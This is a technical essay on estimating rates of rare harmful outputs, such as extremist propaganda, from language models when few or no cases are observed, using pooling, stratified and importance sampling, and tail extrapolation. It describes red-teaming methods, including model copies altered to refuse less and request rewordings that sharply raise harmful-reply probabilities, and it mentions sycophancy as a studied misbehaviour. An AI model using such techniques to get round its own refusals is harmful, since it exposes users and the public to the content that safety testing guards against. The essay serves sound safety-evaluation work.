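| Assumption | Bound with extremism in the estimate of change, per 100,000 | Bound without extremism, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All models share one rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rates vary around a stable level | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The rate drifts from the latest model | 6.0 | 3.7 |

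The same 600,000 clean turns support bounds that differ by a factor of twelve. The drift bound is the safest to publish, since the evidence for a stable level comes from only four models in one series, and a large change in training or in the product could change that level.

### Learning typical rates from other categories

The calculations above use other categories to estimate the size of the changes, but the forecaster can also use them to estimate the rate itself. A hierarchical model treats each category's rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes this partial pooling as a compromise between analysing each group alone and merging all the groups. Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the common average, most strongly for the categories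 with the least data, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose the logarithms of the rates for different categories of disallowed content follow a normal distribution. GPT-5.2's ten other categories had a typical rate of about 15 per 100,000 in real use, and the standard deviation of the logarithms was 1.0, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in the rate. If a further category from the same distribution had no cases in 200,000 turns, its estimated rate would be 1.3 per 100,000. That is about five times the Jeffreys estimate of 0.25 per 100,000, because a very low rate seems implausible given the rates of the other categories.

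OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card reported a zero for extremism in GPT-5.2. From that zero, the same method gives an estimate of 3.1 per 100,000, well above the 0.8 that OpenAI later measured. The estimate is closer to GPT-5.4's rate, but only because extremism happened to become more common.

Researchers have begun to use hierarchical models in AI evaluation, mostly for scores and pass rates. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies one across the tasks in a benchmark to make estimates more stable for tasks with few questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses one when an evaluator can run each question only a few times, and extends it to differences between prompt templates. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a simpler Bayesian model that can include earlier evidence when the evaluator has reason to reuse it.

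These methods still need some observed cases. If every category has a count of zero, the best-fitting common average is as close to zero as the model permits. The estimate then depends on the forecaster's prior for that average, so the forecaster still has to judge a rate without any observed cases, now for the average instead of a single category.

### Testing whether the categories are comparable

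Partial pooling assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, the forecaster has no reason to expect a higher rate in one than in another. This assumption is doubtful for a list of misbehaviours. Developers often add a category because someone has noticed cases of it, but they add others because a single case would be serious. A category added for its seriousness could easily be much rarer than the rest.

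The forecaster can test the assumption by calculating how likely a count of zero would be if the assumption were true. Under the distribution fitted to GPT-5.2's other categories, a new category would have only a 0.2% chance of showing no cases in 200,000 turns. The empty category therefore probably does not belong with the others, and the estimate of 1.3 mainly reflects an assumption that the data contradict.

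Another test is to hide one category at a time and predict it from the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used a related check in a trial comparing novices with a language model to novices with the internet.

The 2026 trial covered five tasks. Its analysts chose a partially pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on observations not used to fit it.

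Extremism fails this test because it rose 17.9-fold with GPT-5.1 and 5.6-fold with GPT-5.4, while the other eight categories give an upward allowance of 2.5. The root mean square of extremism's own three log changes is 2.0, a factor of about 7.5. Small counts explain part of this variation, but a single σ for all nine categories is probably too small for extremism and too large for the others.

Shrinkage can then hide the category that matters most. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) lists lower sensitivity to outliers among the advantages of partial pooling, along with better predictions for new data. In safety testing, the outlier may be the finding. On the logarithmic scale, the shrunken estimate is approximately

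w × observed change, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

and s² is the sampling variance, roughly one divided by the number of cases. Suppose the old rate is known to be 1 per 100,000 and a simulation finds 10 cases in 200,000 turns, a rate of 5. With σ = 0.55, the estimate shrinks to 3.4. If the same rate of 5 came from 4 cases in 80,000 turns, the estimate would be 2.4, and a fivefold rise would look like a little more than a doubling.

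Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the unpooled count next to the pooled estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly argues for reporting detailed results as well as averages. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that choosing broad groups gives a precise estimate sooner but may hide differences within them.

The forecaster can also assume that a minority of categories are volatile. If one category in nine has a σ of 2.0, as extremism does, and the rest have 0.55, the 95% allowance falls from 4.0 to 3.1, but the 99% allowance rises from 7 to 15. This happens because most categories are steadier than the single-σ model implies and a few are much less steady.

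A category with no observed cases may well have a volatile rate, since extremism, the rarest of the nine categories, did. If its rate rose as much as extremism's, the bound of 1.5 per 100,000 for the old model would become about 40 per 100,000 for the new one. But rare categories aren't always volatile, and the rate for self-harm, the next rarest, never changed by more than a factor of 1.4 between models. One volatile category isn't enough to show that rarer categories are more volatile, but it is a good reason to keep extremism in the estimate of σ and use 6.0 instead of 3.7.

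### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Developers often have reasons to believe that a new model is safer than the old one, so assuming only that it is no worse seems cautious. Engineers make the same argument when a nuclear plant replaces its protection software. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues examined what this argument justifies in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). They use the probability that a system fails when called on, which corresponds to the rate per turn here.

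In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001", instead of choosing a complete prior. The method then finds the worst result across all priors that agree with those beliefs. This avoids a difficulty with hierarchical models, which require truly comparable earlier systems and a prior for every possible relationship between the systems.

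Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p, the worst-case expected value for the new system before any tests is

1 − c × (1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 10%, because the remaining 10% of belief could be that the system fails every time. Clean tests quickly rule out such extreme cases. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The worst-case value then falls to 0.0051 after 10 clean tests and 0.00104 after 1,000.

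The worst-case value never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the stated beliefs allow the old system to be exactly at its limit and the new one to be exactly as good. No number of clean tests can rule that out. The assessor can get a value below 0.001 by justifying stronger beliefs about the old system. For example, with a 50% probability that the old system is perfect, the worst-case value after 10,000 clean tests is 0.000037. But such a belief is hard to justify for a language model, which usually gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

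Suppose a predecessor has 200,000 clean turns and a new model has 200,000 clean simulated turns. If the forecaster is 95% sure that the old rate is below 1.5 per 100,000 and 90% sure that the new model is no worse, the method gives a worst-case expected rate of 1.53 per 100,000 for the new model. If the forecaster is only 50% sure that the new model is no worse, the rate rises to 1.66. Both rates are more than six times the Jeffreys mean.

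OpenAI's record gives little support for a c much above one half. Of the 27 changes, 14 were rises and 13 were falls. A forecaster who claims 90% confidence needs specific evidence about the new model, such as training aimed at that behaviour.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one can be optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good.

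For example, suppose the old model's rate is equally likely to be 10 or 0.1 per 100,000. If the new model had the same two possible rates, 200,000 clean turns would practically rule out 10 and leave an estimate of 0.1. Now suppose the new model's higher possible rate is 1 instead of 10. A rate of 1 has a 14% chance of producing no cases in 200,000 turns, so the clean sample does not rule it out. Because the improvement makes the higher rate harder to detect, the estimate is 0.23 per 100,000 instead of 0.1, even though the new model is never worse than the old one.

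The difference can grow as testing continues. In one of the paper's examples, the old system has an average failure probability of about 0.001 and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, using the old distribution as the prior gives an estimate of 0.9 per 100,000. The worst case consistent with the assessor's certainty is 2.6 per 100,000.

A change of environment raises the same issue. Ariane 5's designers reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new conditions would be no more demanding. A model that keeps its weights but gains new tools or new users needs the same scrutiny as a new model, because its old record comes from different conditions.

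### Regression for rare events

Regression can carry evidence between models by relating the chance of a case to known features, such as the topic of a conversation or the model's score on another test. The usual method for outcomes that either happen or don't is logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x

where x is the feature, β₁ is its effect and β₀ sets the overall level. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned political scientists that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars, and proposed corrections.

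One correction removes a bias in β₀. R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* gives the formula for a simple model, in which π is the share of events among n observations:

bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / [nπ(1 − π)]

For a rare event this is close to −1/(2K), where K is the number of cases. With 20 cases, the estimated rate is about 2.5% too low, and with 2 cases it is about 22% too low. With no cases, the formula is undefined. Allison (2012) points out in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the difficulty comes from having few cases, not from rarity itself. He regards 20 events in 1,000 observations as a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 as ample, although the rate is the same.

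King and Zeng's other correction is for studies that deliberately collect extra cases of a rare event. It adjusts the results to the event's true share of the population, which users of the statistics package Zelig must supply. A forecaster with no observed cases can't use this correction, because that share is what they are trying to estimate and they have no cases to reweight.

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* also mentions a method that David Firth published in 1993. Firth's method multiplies the likelihood by a Jeffreys prior for the coefficients, which reduces the bias during fitting. It is particularly useful when one group has cases and another has none. If an old model had no cases in 200,000 turns and a new one had 8 in the same number, ordinary logistic regression would give no finite estimate of the increase. Firth's method would estimate an increase by a factor of 8.5/0.5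 = 17.

If neither model has any cases, Firth's method still gives an estimate, but it comes from the prior. With no features, the method is the same as Jeffreys smoothing. With a feature that identifies the model, it smooths each model's count of zero separately, so the model with the larger sample appears safer.

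## Sampling where the behaviour is more likely

If no earlier model has produced a case, an evaluator can try to produce some. When the behaviour is rare, it takes far less work to sample where it is more common, and then correct for the oversampling, than to wait for cases in ordinary traffic. A test made of hard prompts lacks that correction, so an evaluator can use it to find failures but not to estimate their rate in ordinary traffic.

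These methods are good at replacing an estimate of zero with a positive one, but much worse at lowering the upper bound, which depends mostly on the traffic and replies they sample least.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides traffic into parts, samples each part separately and weights each result by the part's share of traffic:

estimated rate = W₁ × (K₁ / n₁) + W₂ × (K₂ / n₂) + …

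Here W is a part's share of all turns, n is the number of turns graded from that part, and K is the number of cases among those graded. A classifier that takes little compute to run might divide the turns by flagging users' messages that touch on extremism.

Suppose the classifier flags 1% of traffic, and the true rate is 100 cases per 100,000 turns in the flagged part and 0.1 in the rest, which makes about 1.1 overall. A uniform sample of 200,000 turns would contain about two cases and give an estimate with a standard error of 0.74 per 100,000. If the evaluator instead grades 100,000 turns from each part, the flagged sample contains about 100 cases, and the standard error of the overall estimate falls to 0.33.

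The result is different when both samples are clean. The chance of finding no cases in either is about

e^(−(n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂))

which is above 5% only while n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ is below 3. The highest overall rate that satisfies this condition puts all the cases in the part with the largest share per graded turn:

upper bound = 3 × (the larger of W₁/n₁ and W₂/n₂)

With 100,000 turns from each part, the bound is 3 × 0.99/100,000, or about 3 per 100,000. That is twice the bound of 1.5 per 100,000 from 200,000 uniformly sampled turns, for the same amount of grading. The flagged part could account for at most 0.03 per 100,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged 99%, which received only half the sample.

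Changing how the sample is split between the parts doesn't help, because the bound is smallest when each part's sample is proportional to its share of traffic, and even then it equals 3/N, the same as for a uniform sample. After a zero count, stratification improves the bound only if the forecaster has evidence that the behaviour is rarer in the unflagged part. The table gives the bound for different versions of that evidence, with 100,000 clean turns from each part.

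| What the forecaster knows about the rate in unflagged traffic | 95% upper bound on the overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.97 |
| No higher than in flagged traffic | 1.50 |
| At most a tenth of the flagged rate | 0.30 |
| At most a hundredth | 0.06 |
| At most a thousandth | 0.03 |

The requirement is easier to meet than it looks. If a flag covers 1% of traffic and catches only half of all cases, the unflagged rate is 1/99 of the flagged rate. The bound would then be 0.06 per 100,000, which is 1/25 of the uniform sample's bound.

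It is hard to show that the flag catches half the cases when there are no cases to check. The forecaster can test it on failures from hard prompts or on planted requests, but people tend to look for failures in obviously risky conversations, so those examples will probably make the flag look better than it is. Cases from a uniform sample of an earlier model's conversations are a more reliable test. For a successor to GPT-5.4, for example, OpenAI could run the flag on the 32 or so extremist responses that its graders found in real use and count how many it catches.

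Smoothing can also distort the weighted estimate. If the flagged sample has 8 cases and the unflagged sample has none, the estimate is 0.08 per 100,000. Adding half a case to the unflagged sample raises it by 0.5 per 100,000, so the prior contributes about six times as much as the observed cases. It is clearer to report 0.08 as the contribution from flagged traffic and give a separate bound for the rest.

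### Repeating the same prompt

A language model usually chooses each word at random from a distribution, so one prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The per-prompt probability, written φ below, is the chance that a fixed prompt yields the harmful behaviour on any one attempt. If an evaluator samples k independent replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

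1 − (1 − φ)^k

Most safety tests take one reply or a few from each prompt, so they nearly always miss a φ of 1 in 1,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this matters. They gave five small models with public weights 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without any of the tricks people use to get past refusals. For each request, each model first gave one "greedy" reply, always picking the most probable next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled replies. A grading model scored the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

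| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a test with one greedy reply per request would have found no harmful behaviour on about 98% of the requests, although the true rate was above zero for most of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also look equally safe in the greedy test, but not after repeated sampling.

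The 74% is a share of requests, not a failure rate. A request counts whether 1 or 5,000 of its 10,000 replies were harmful. For the other 26%, the rule of three puts φ below about 3 in 10,000, so a widely used product could still fail many times.

The measure is also very sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have at least one flagged reply for 63% of requests. However, false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result. Even if every flag on Olmo-3-7B's replies were wrong, the same error rate would produce flags for only 17.9% of Llama's requests, assuming the grader is equally accurate on both models.

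The rate also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 replies to each prompt from a small Google model and found that failures rose from about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. These failures are far from rare and include incoherent replies. Raising the temperature is an easy way to find more of them, but the deployed product may not use the setting at which the rate was measured. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater warns that shared server conditions could also make repeated replies less independent than the formula assumes.

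### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling requires many replies when φ is small. If φ is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 100,000 replies to get ten harmful ones on average. Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed by drawing them from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the behaviour more often.

Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test (the target) gives the complete reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The per-prompt probability is the total probability of all the harmful replies:

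φ = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability that the proposal gives the same reply. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

φ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

This is an average over replies from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw k replies from the proposal, grade them, and calculate

estimate of φ = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each harmful reply counts as a fraction of a case, equal to the target's probability of writing it divided by its probability under the sampling method. Both probabilities can be calculated exactly by multiplying the probabilities that the language model assigns to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the reply. This requires access to the target's weights, or at least its full token probabilities, so a developer can use the method on its own model but most outside evaluators cannot.

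Suppose the target gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal gives one 1 time in 5, with every harmful reply 2,000 times more probable under the proposal. Among 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a case, so the estimate is 0.05 cases in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies for the same precision, and 500 ordinary replies would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

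Real proposals do much less well, because the weights p(x)/q(x) vary. The variance of the estimate is

(1/k) × [Σ p(x)² × h(x) / q(x) − φ²]

The sum becomes large if the target is fairly likely to write some harmful reply that the proposal hardly ever writes. Long replies make this worse. If the two models' probabilities differ by 3% at each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 200-token reply differ by a factor of about 400. A few replies with large weights can then determine the estimate.

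The variance would be zero if the proposal wrote only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing how the target fails, so Angell and colleagues approximated it. They altered a copy of the target to make it less inclined to refuse, and they could adjust the strength of the change. A stronger change produces more harmful replies, but they resemble the target's own harmful replies less closely.

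They used two techniques to keep the altered copy close to the target model. In one, the altered copy writes only the beginning of the reply and the target finishes it. The later tokens then have the same probabilities in p and q, which cancel, so only the opening affects the weight. The other technique blends the two models' probabilities at every token. They tried a range of settings on 10% of the requests, kept the one that gave the most probability to the harmful replies they had found, after reweighting, and used that single proposal for every request.

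Angell and colleagues used this method to match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and they report estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested for flattery of the user's opinions and for invented facts, two kinds of misbehaviour that can follow harmless questions, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

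The accuracy check omits the requests that matter most to a forecaster with no observed cases. The researchers compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary replies and left out every request for which those replies contained no harm. Based on the table above, that would exclude 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B.

The reference values are also imprecise near the bottom of the range. One harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with any φ between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The comparison therefore supports the method for probabilities well above 1 in 10,000, but only moderately near that level and hardly at all below it.

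Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The most harmful rewording of one request, about demeaning people because of their gender, raised Phi-4's estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Direct sampling on 100 requests confirmed the general pattern. With the original wording, 11% of requests produced a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 attempts, and with the worst rewording, 61% did. A tiny φ for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond when a user asks for the same thing in other words.

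### Routes to harm that the proposal never takes

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can. This shared-support condition requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) × h(x) is above zero. If the proposal cannot produce some kind of harmful reply, that kind never enters the sum, and drawing more samples makes the estimate converge on the wrong value.

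Language models normally satisfy the condition in theory, because they assign every token a probability above zero. Some products cut off the least likely tokens, however, and a proposal with such a cut-off can violate the condition. Even when the condition holds, a probability may be far too small to matter in a sample of ordinary size.

Suppose the target can produce extremist propaganda in two ways. It complies openly in 1 in 10,000 replies and writes propaganda inside fiction in 3 in 10,000, so φ is 4 in 10,000. The proposal complies openly very often but writes the fictional version only once in a million replies. A sample of 500 replies from the proposal will contain no fictional version 99.95% of the time, and the estimate will then be close to 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true value.

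In the remaining 0.05% of samples, one fictional reply appears with a weight of 300 and raises the estimate to about 60%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average estimate over all possible samples is exactly right, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

The standard error does not reveal the problem because it is calculated only from the replies in the sample. If those replies all comply openly and have similar weights, the error looks small. An extremely low estimate may be a sign of the problem. When the estimate was 5 in a trillion, the harmful replies from the proposal must have been extremely unlikely to come from Phi-4 itself. Phi-4 may be that safe on that wording, or its most likely failures may take a form that the proposal did not produce. Direct sampling could not settle which explanation is right, since at that rate an evaluator would need about 200 billion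 replies to expect one harmful case.

Evaluators can limit how large the weights get by drawing a fixed share of replies from the target model itself, a technique known as defensive sampling. If the share is α, no reply can have a weight above 1/α, so a share of 10% caps the weights at 10. Blending the two models token by token, as Angell and colleagues did, gives a looser cap, because the 1/α limit then applies to each token and the limits multiply over the length of the reply.

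Defensive sampling prevents wild estimates, but it does little to find the route that the proposal misses. If 10% of 500 replies are drawn from the target, that is only about 50 replies. If none of those is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the combined probability of all routes that the proposal never takes. As with unflagged traffic, the bound depends on the small sample from the part that was sampled less.

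Testers can also look for a missing route in ways that take less computation. Anyone with both models can calculate the probability of any text, so a tester who suspects the fictional version can write a few examples and compare p with q. If a reply is much more probable under the target than under the proposal, the proposal may be missing that route. The tester can also build a second proposal in a different way. If the two estimates differ by more than chance allows, at least one proposal has probably missed something. The higher estimate is usually safer to use because a missed route can only lower the result.

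### Searching without a first failure

The methods above work best when somebody has already seen the behaviour. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when nobody has. The title refers to systems that succeed 99.999% of the time. The researchers tested three small models on school mathematics problems generated from templates, with about 100,000 versions of each problem. They collected several answers to each version and counted a failure when most of them were wrong.

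The failures clustered. For one model and template, 82% involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used this pattern to learn a better sampling distribution. They started with uniform sampling, shifted probability towards the values that appeared in failures, and repeated the process ten times. They then reweighted the results and included some uniform sampling as a safeguard. In the best case, this required 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for the same precision. Most gains were far smaller, often 2 to 10 times, and a few settings gained nothing. Even in the best-case setting, the gain was only about 6% when the model answered each problem 4 times instead of 16.

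A round with no failures leaves the method's sampling distribution unchanged. For pairs of model and template with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues could report only the exact binomial bound that uniform sampling gives, which is 0.53 per 100,000 at their confidence level. The gains may also not carry over to requests for extremist material, which lack the fixed list of values to vary and the definite right answer that mathematics problems have.

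Researchers can check their estimates at much lower probabilities in an earlier, more formal version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random prompt leads to one particular token when the model always chooses the most probable next token, so that the only randomness is in the prompts. Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one to four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each combination of model and prompt type, which gave them reliable values for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the target tokens even once.

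Importance sampling did best. It draws prompts from a proposal distribution shifted towards tokens that make the target output more likely. But it only works if at least one sampled prompt triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero, even though the true probability is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

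They therefore also tried methods that need no example of the failure. The better method records the model's internal state on many random prompts and splits each state into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 states this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect a probability of one in a billion. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Many of the methods' raw estimates were still zero, and the researchers adjusted them using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a forecaster would not know.

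Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to that adjustment and to the assumption of independence, which they found tends to make estimates for rare outputs too high. Their alternative, multilevel splitting, approaches the rare event in stages:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(event, given the last level)

Each level is a score that measures how close the model is to producing the target token. The algorithm keeps the internal states that reach one level, makes varied copies of them and checks which copies reach the next. If each step has a probability of one in ten, nine steps together have a probability of one in a billion, but the algorithm only has to estimate the one-in-ten probabilities.

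When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was more accurate than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting also draws its copies from a fitted approximation to the model's internal states, so errors in that approximation affect the result.

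Near misses could help a forecaster who has observed no cases. A grader that scores severity might find many replies that come close to extremist propaganda but none that qualify, and those replies could guide a search for worse ones. This use of near misses remains speculative, because Parulekar and Liu, like Wu and Hilton, tested only single-token outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, points out that a developer could block a dangerous token with a filter. The behaviours that worry developers usually take many tokens, and often a series of actions.

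### Guaranteed lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids sampling error. It treats all the possible replies to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model provides the exact probability of every branch. The algorithm uses the model's internal state to choose which branches to explore, favouring those that look most likely to lead to harm. When it reaches a harmful reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total.

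The total can never exceed φ, because it sums the probabilities of only some of the harmful replies, while φ sums them all. If the search is badly guided, the total is too low to be useful, but it is still a valid lower bound. This bound therefore needs no confidence level, unlike the ones from sampling.

The guarantee is only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, so it can prove that a model is capable of one but not that such replies are rare. It covers one prompt, one maximum length and one set of sampling settings, and it holds only if the grader's labels are correct. In three of the experiments the grader was a short list of forbidden words, so a reply that contained one of them while refusing to help would count as harmful.

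In the experiments, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test. The new lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million, and many were below one in a billion. The upper bounds, from the usual exact formula, were between about 4% and 28%, because 1,000 tokens amount to only a dozen to a hundred replies. In one test the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion and the upper bound was 26%. That result shows that harm is possible, but the range is too wide to help much in choosing a forecast.

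The same tree could in principle provide a guaranteed upper bound on φ, if the search added up the probabilities of complete harmless replies and subtracted the total from one. But to show that φ is below 1 in 100,000, the search would have to find harmless replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.999%. That may be feasible for a prompt that nearly always gets the same short refusal, but not for an ordinary conversation.

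### Combining the methods

A forecaster needs a rate for traffic, which is the average of φ over the prompts people send. The evaluator can estimate it by oversampling both prompts and replies. To do this, the evaluator draws flagged prompts at random, samples one reply to each from the less safe proposal, and averages the reweighted results. Multiplying this average by the share of traffic that is flagged gives the contribution of flagged prompts to prevalence. Sampling one reply to each of many prompts is usually better than sampling many replies to a few, because φ varies so much between prompts.

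Sampling only flagged prompts and using importance sampling each reduce the number of replies needed, and the reductions multiply. If importance sampling were as efficient here as in the tests by Angell and colleagues, 100,000 reweighted replies would be equivalent to at least a million ordinary replies to flagged prompts. A uniform sample would need 100 million turns to contain a million such replies. It is uncertain whether importance sampling would be as efficient for larger models and longer conversations.

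Suppose the reweighted average is 20 per 100,000 flagged turns. If 1% of traffic is flagged, this adds 0.2 per 100,000 to the overall rate. If other evidence shows that the flag catches at least 80% of cases, the overall rate is between 0.2 and 0.25 per 100,000, before allowing for sampling error or routes that the proposal missed. At such rates, a uniform sample of 200,000 turns would contain no cases more than 60% of the time. Without the evidence about the flag, the forecaster still has a positive estimate for flagged traffic, but can set an upper bound for the rest only from graded unflagged turns.

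## Extrapolating from per-prompt probabilities

A test that produces no harmful replies can still show how likely the model was to give one. The per-prompt probability of a harmful reply, φ, is continuous, so it carries information that a yes-or-no count loses. If φ is 1 in 10,000 for one prompt and 1 in a billion for another, a single reply to each will almost certainly be harmless, even though the first prompt is 100,000 times as likely to produce a harmful reply.

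In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their method on this difference. They measure φ for a small set of evaluation prompts, see how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend that trend to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive after release. The forecast is for the model they measured, so a forecast for its successor must also allow for changes between the models.

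### Measuring how close each prompt comes

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when φ is small, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a method that needs only a single pass through the model. For each dangerous question, they wrote one sentence that would answer it, then calculated the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. In a variant, they gave the model the start of the sentence and calculated the probability of its most informative word. That probability is higher, but it assumes an attacker can write the opening of the model's reply.

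A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one specific sentence may be far below φ. Angell and colleagues criticise Jones and colleagues for relying on such hand-crafted proxies, and suggest using their own importance-sampling estimates of φ instead. The criticism is fair for the main experiments, though Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled replies.

Pernice and Aranguri offer another way to estimate these probabilities in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They blend a small model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. They then measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. They tested this on requests that had produced no compliance in 100 replies. The method identified which requests would produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000, and matched ordinary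 sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. The test measured only how well the method separated these requests from the rest, so the estimated probabilities could still be wrong.

### Why the tail might be a straight line

Jones and colleagues convert each φ into a score:

z = −log(−log φ)

where log is the natural logarithm. A φ of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 100 has −1.53, and one half has 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can continue indefinitely without ever implying a probability above 1.

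The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, resembles the central limit theorem but applies to maxima instead of averages. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family, in which

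P(highest of N scores ≤ z) = e^(−e^(−(z − μ)/β))

with μ setting the position of the distribution and β its spread. Now let S(z) be the share of all prompts that score above z. The chance that N independent prompts all score z or less is (1 − S(z))^N, which is close to e^(−N × S(z)). Both expressions give the probability of the same event, so

N × S(z) = e^(−(z − μ)/β)

and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

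log S(z) = a × z + b

where a = −1/β and b = μ/β − log N.

Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training that language models belong to the Gumbel family, which the theorem does not establish. A model's error falls along a predictable curve as training continues. Searching through more prompts for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only experiments can show whether the line fits.

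### Fitting and extending the line

The forecaster ranks the m evaluation prompts by score and estimates that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts would score above the i-th highest. Ordinary least squares then fits a and b to the ten highest scores. In a deployment of n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

z(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and φ = e^(−e^(−z)) converts the score back to a probability. The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has the sign of b reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version.

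The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator measures φ for 999 prompts, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The table shows three of these scores, followed by forecasts from the line.

| Prompt | Share of prompts that score higher | φ | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th highest measured | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | −2.44 |
| 5th highest measured | 1 in 200 | 1 in 47,000 | −2.38 |
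| Highest measured | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
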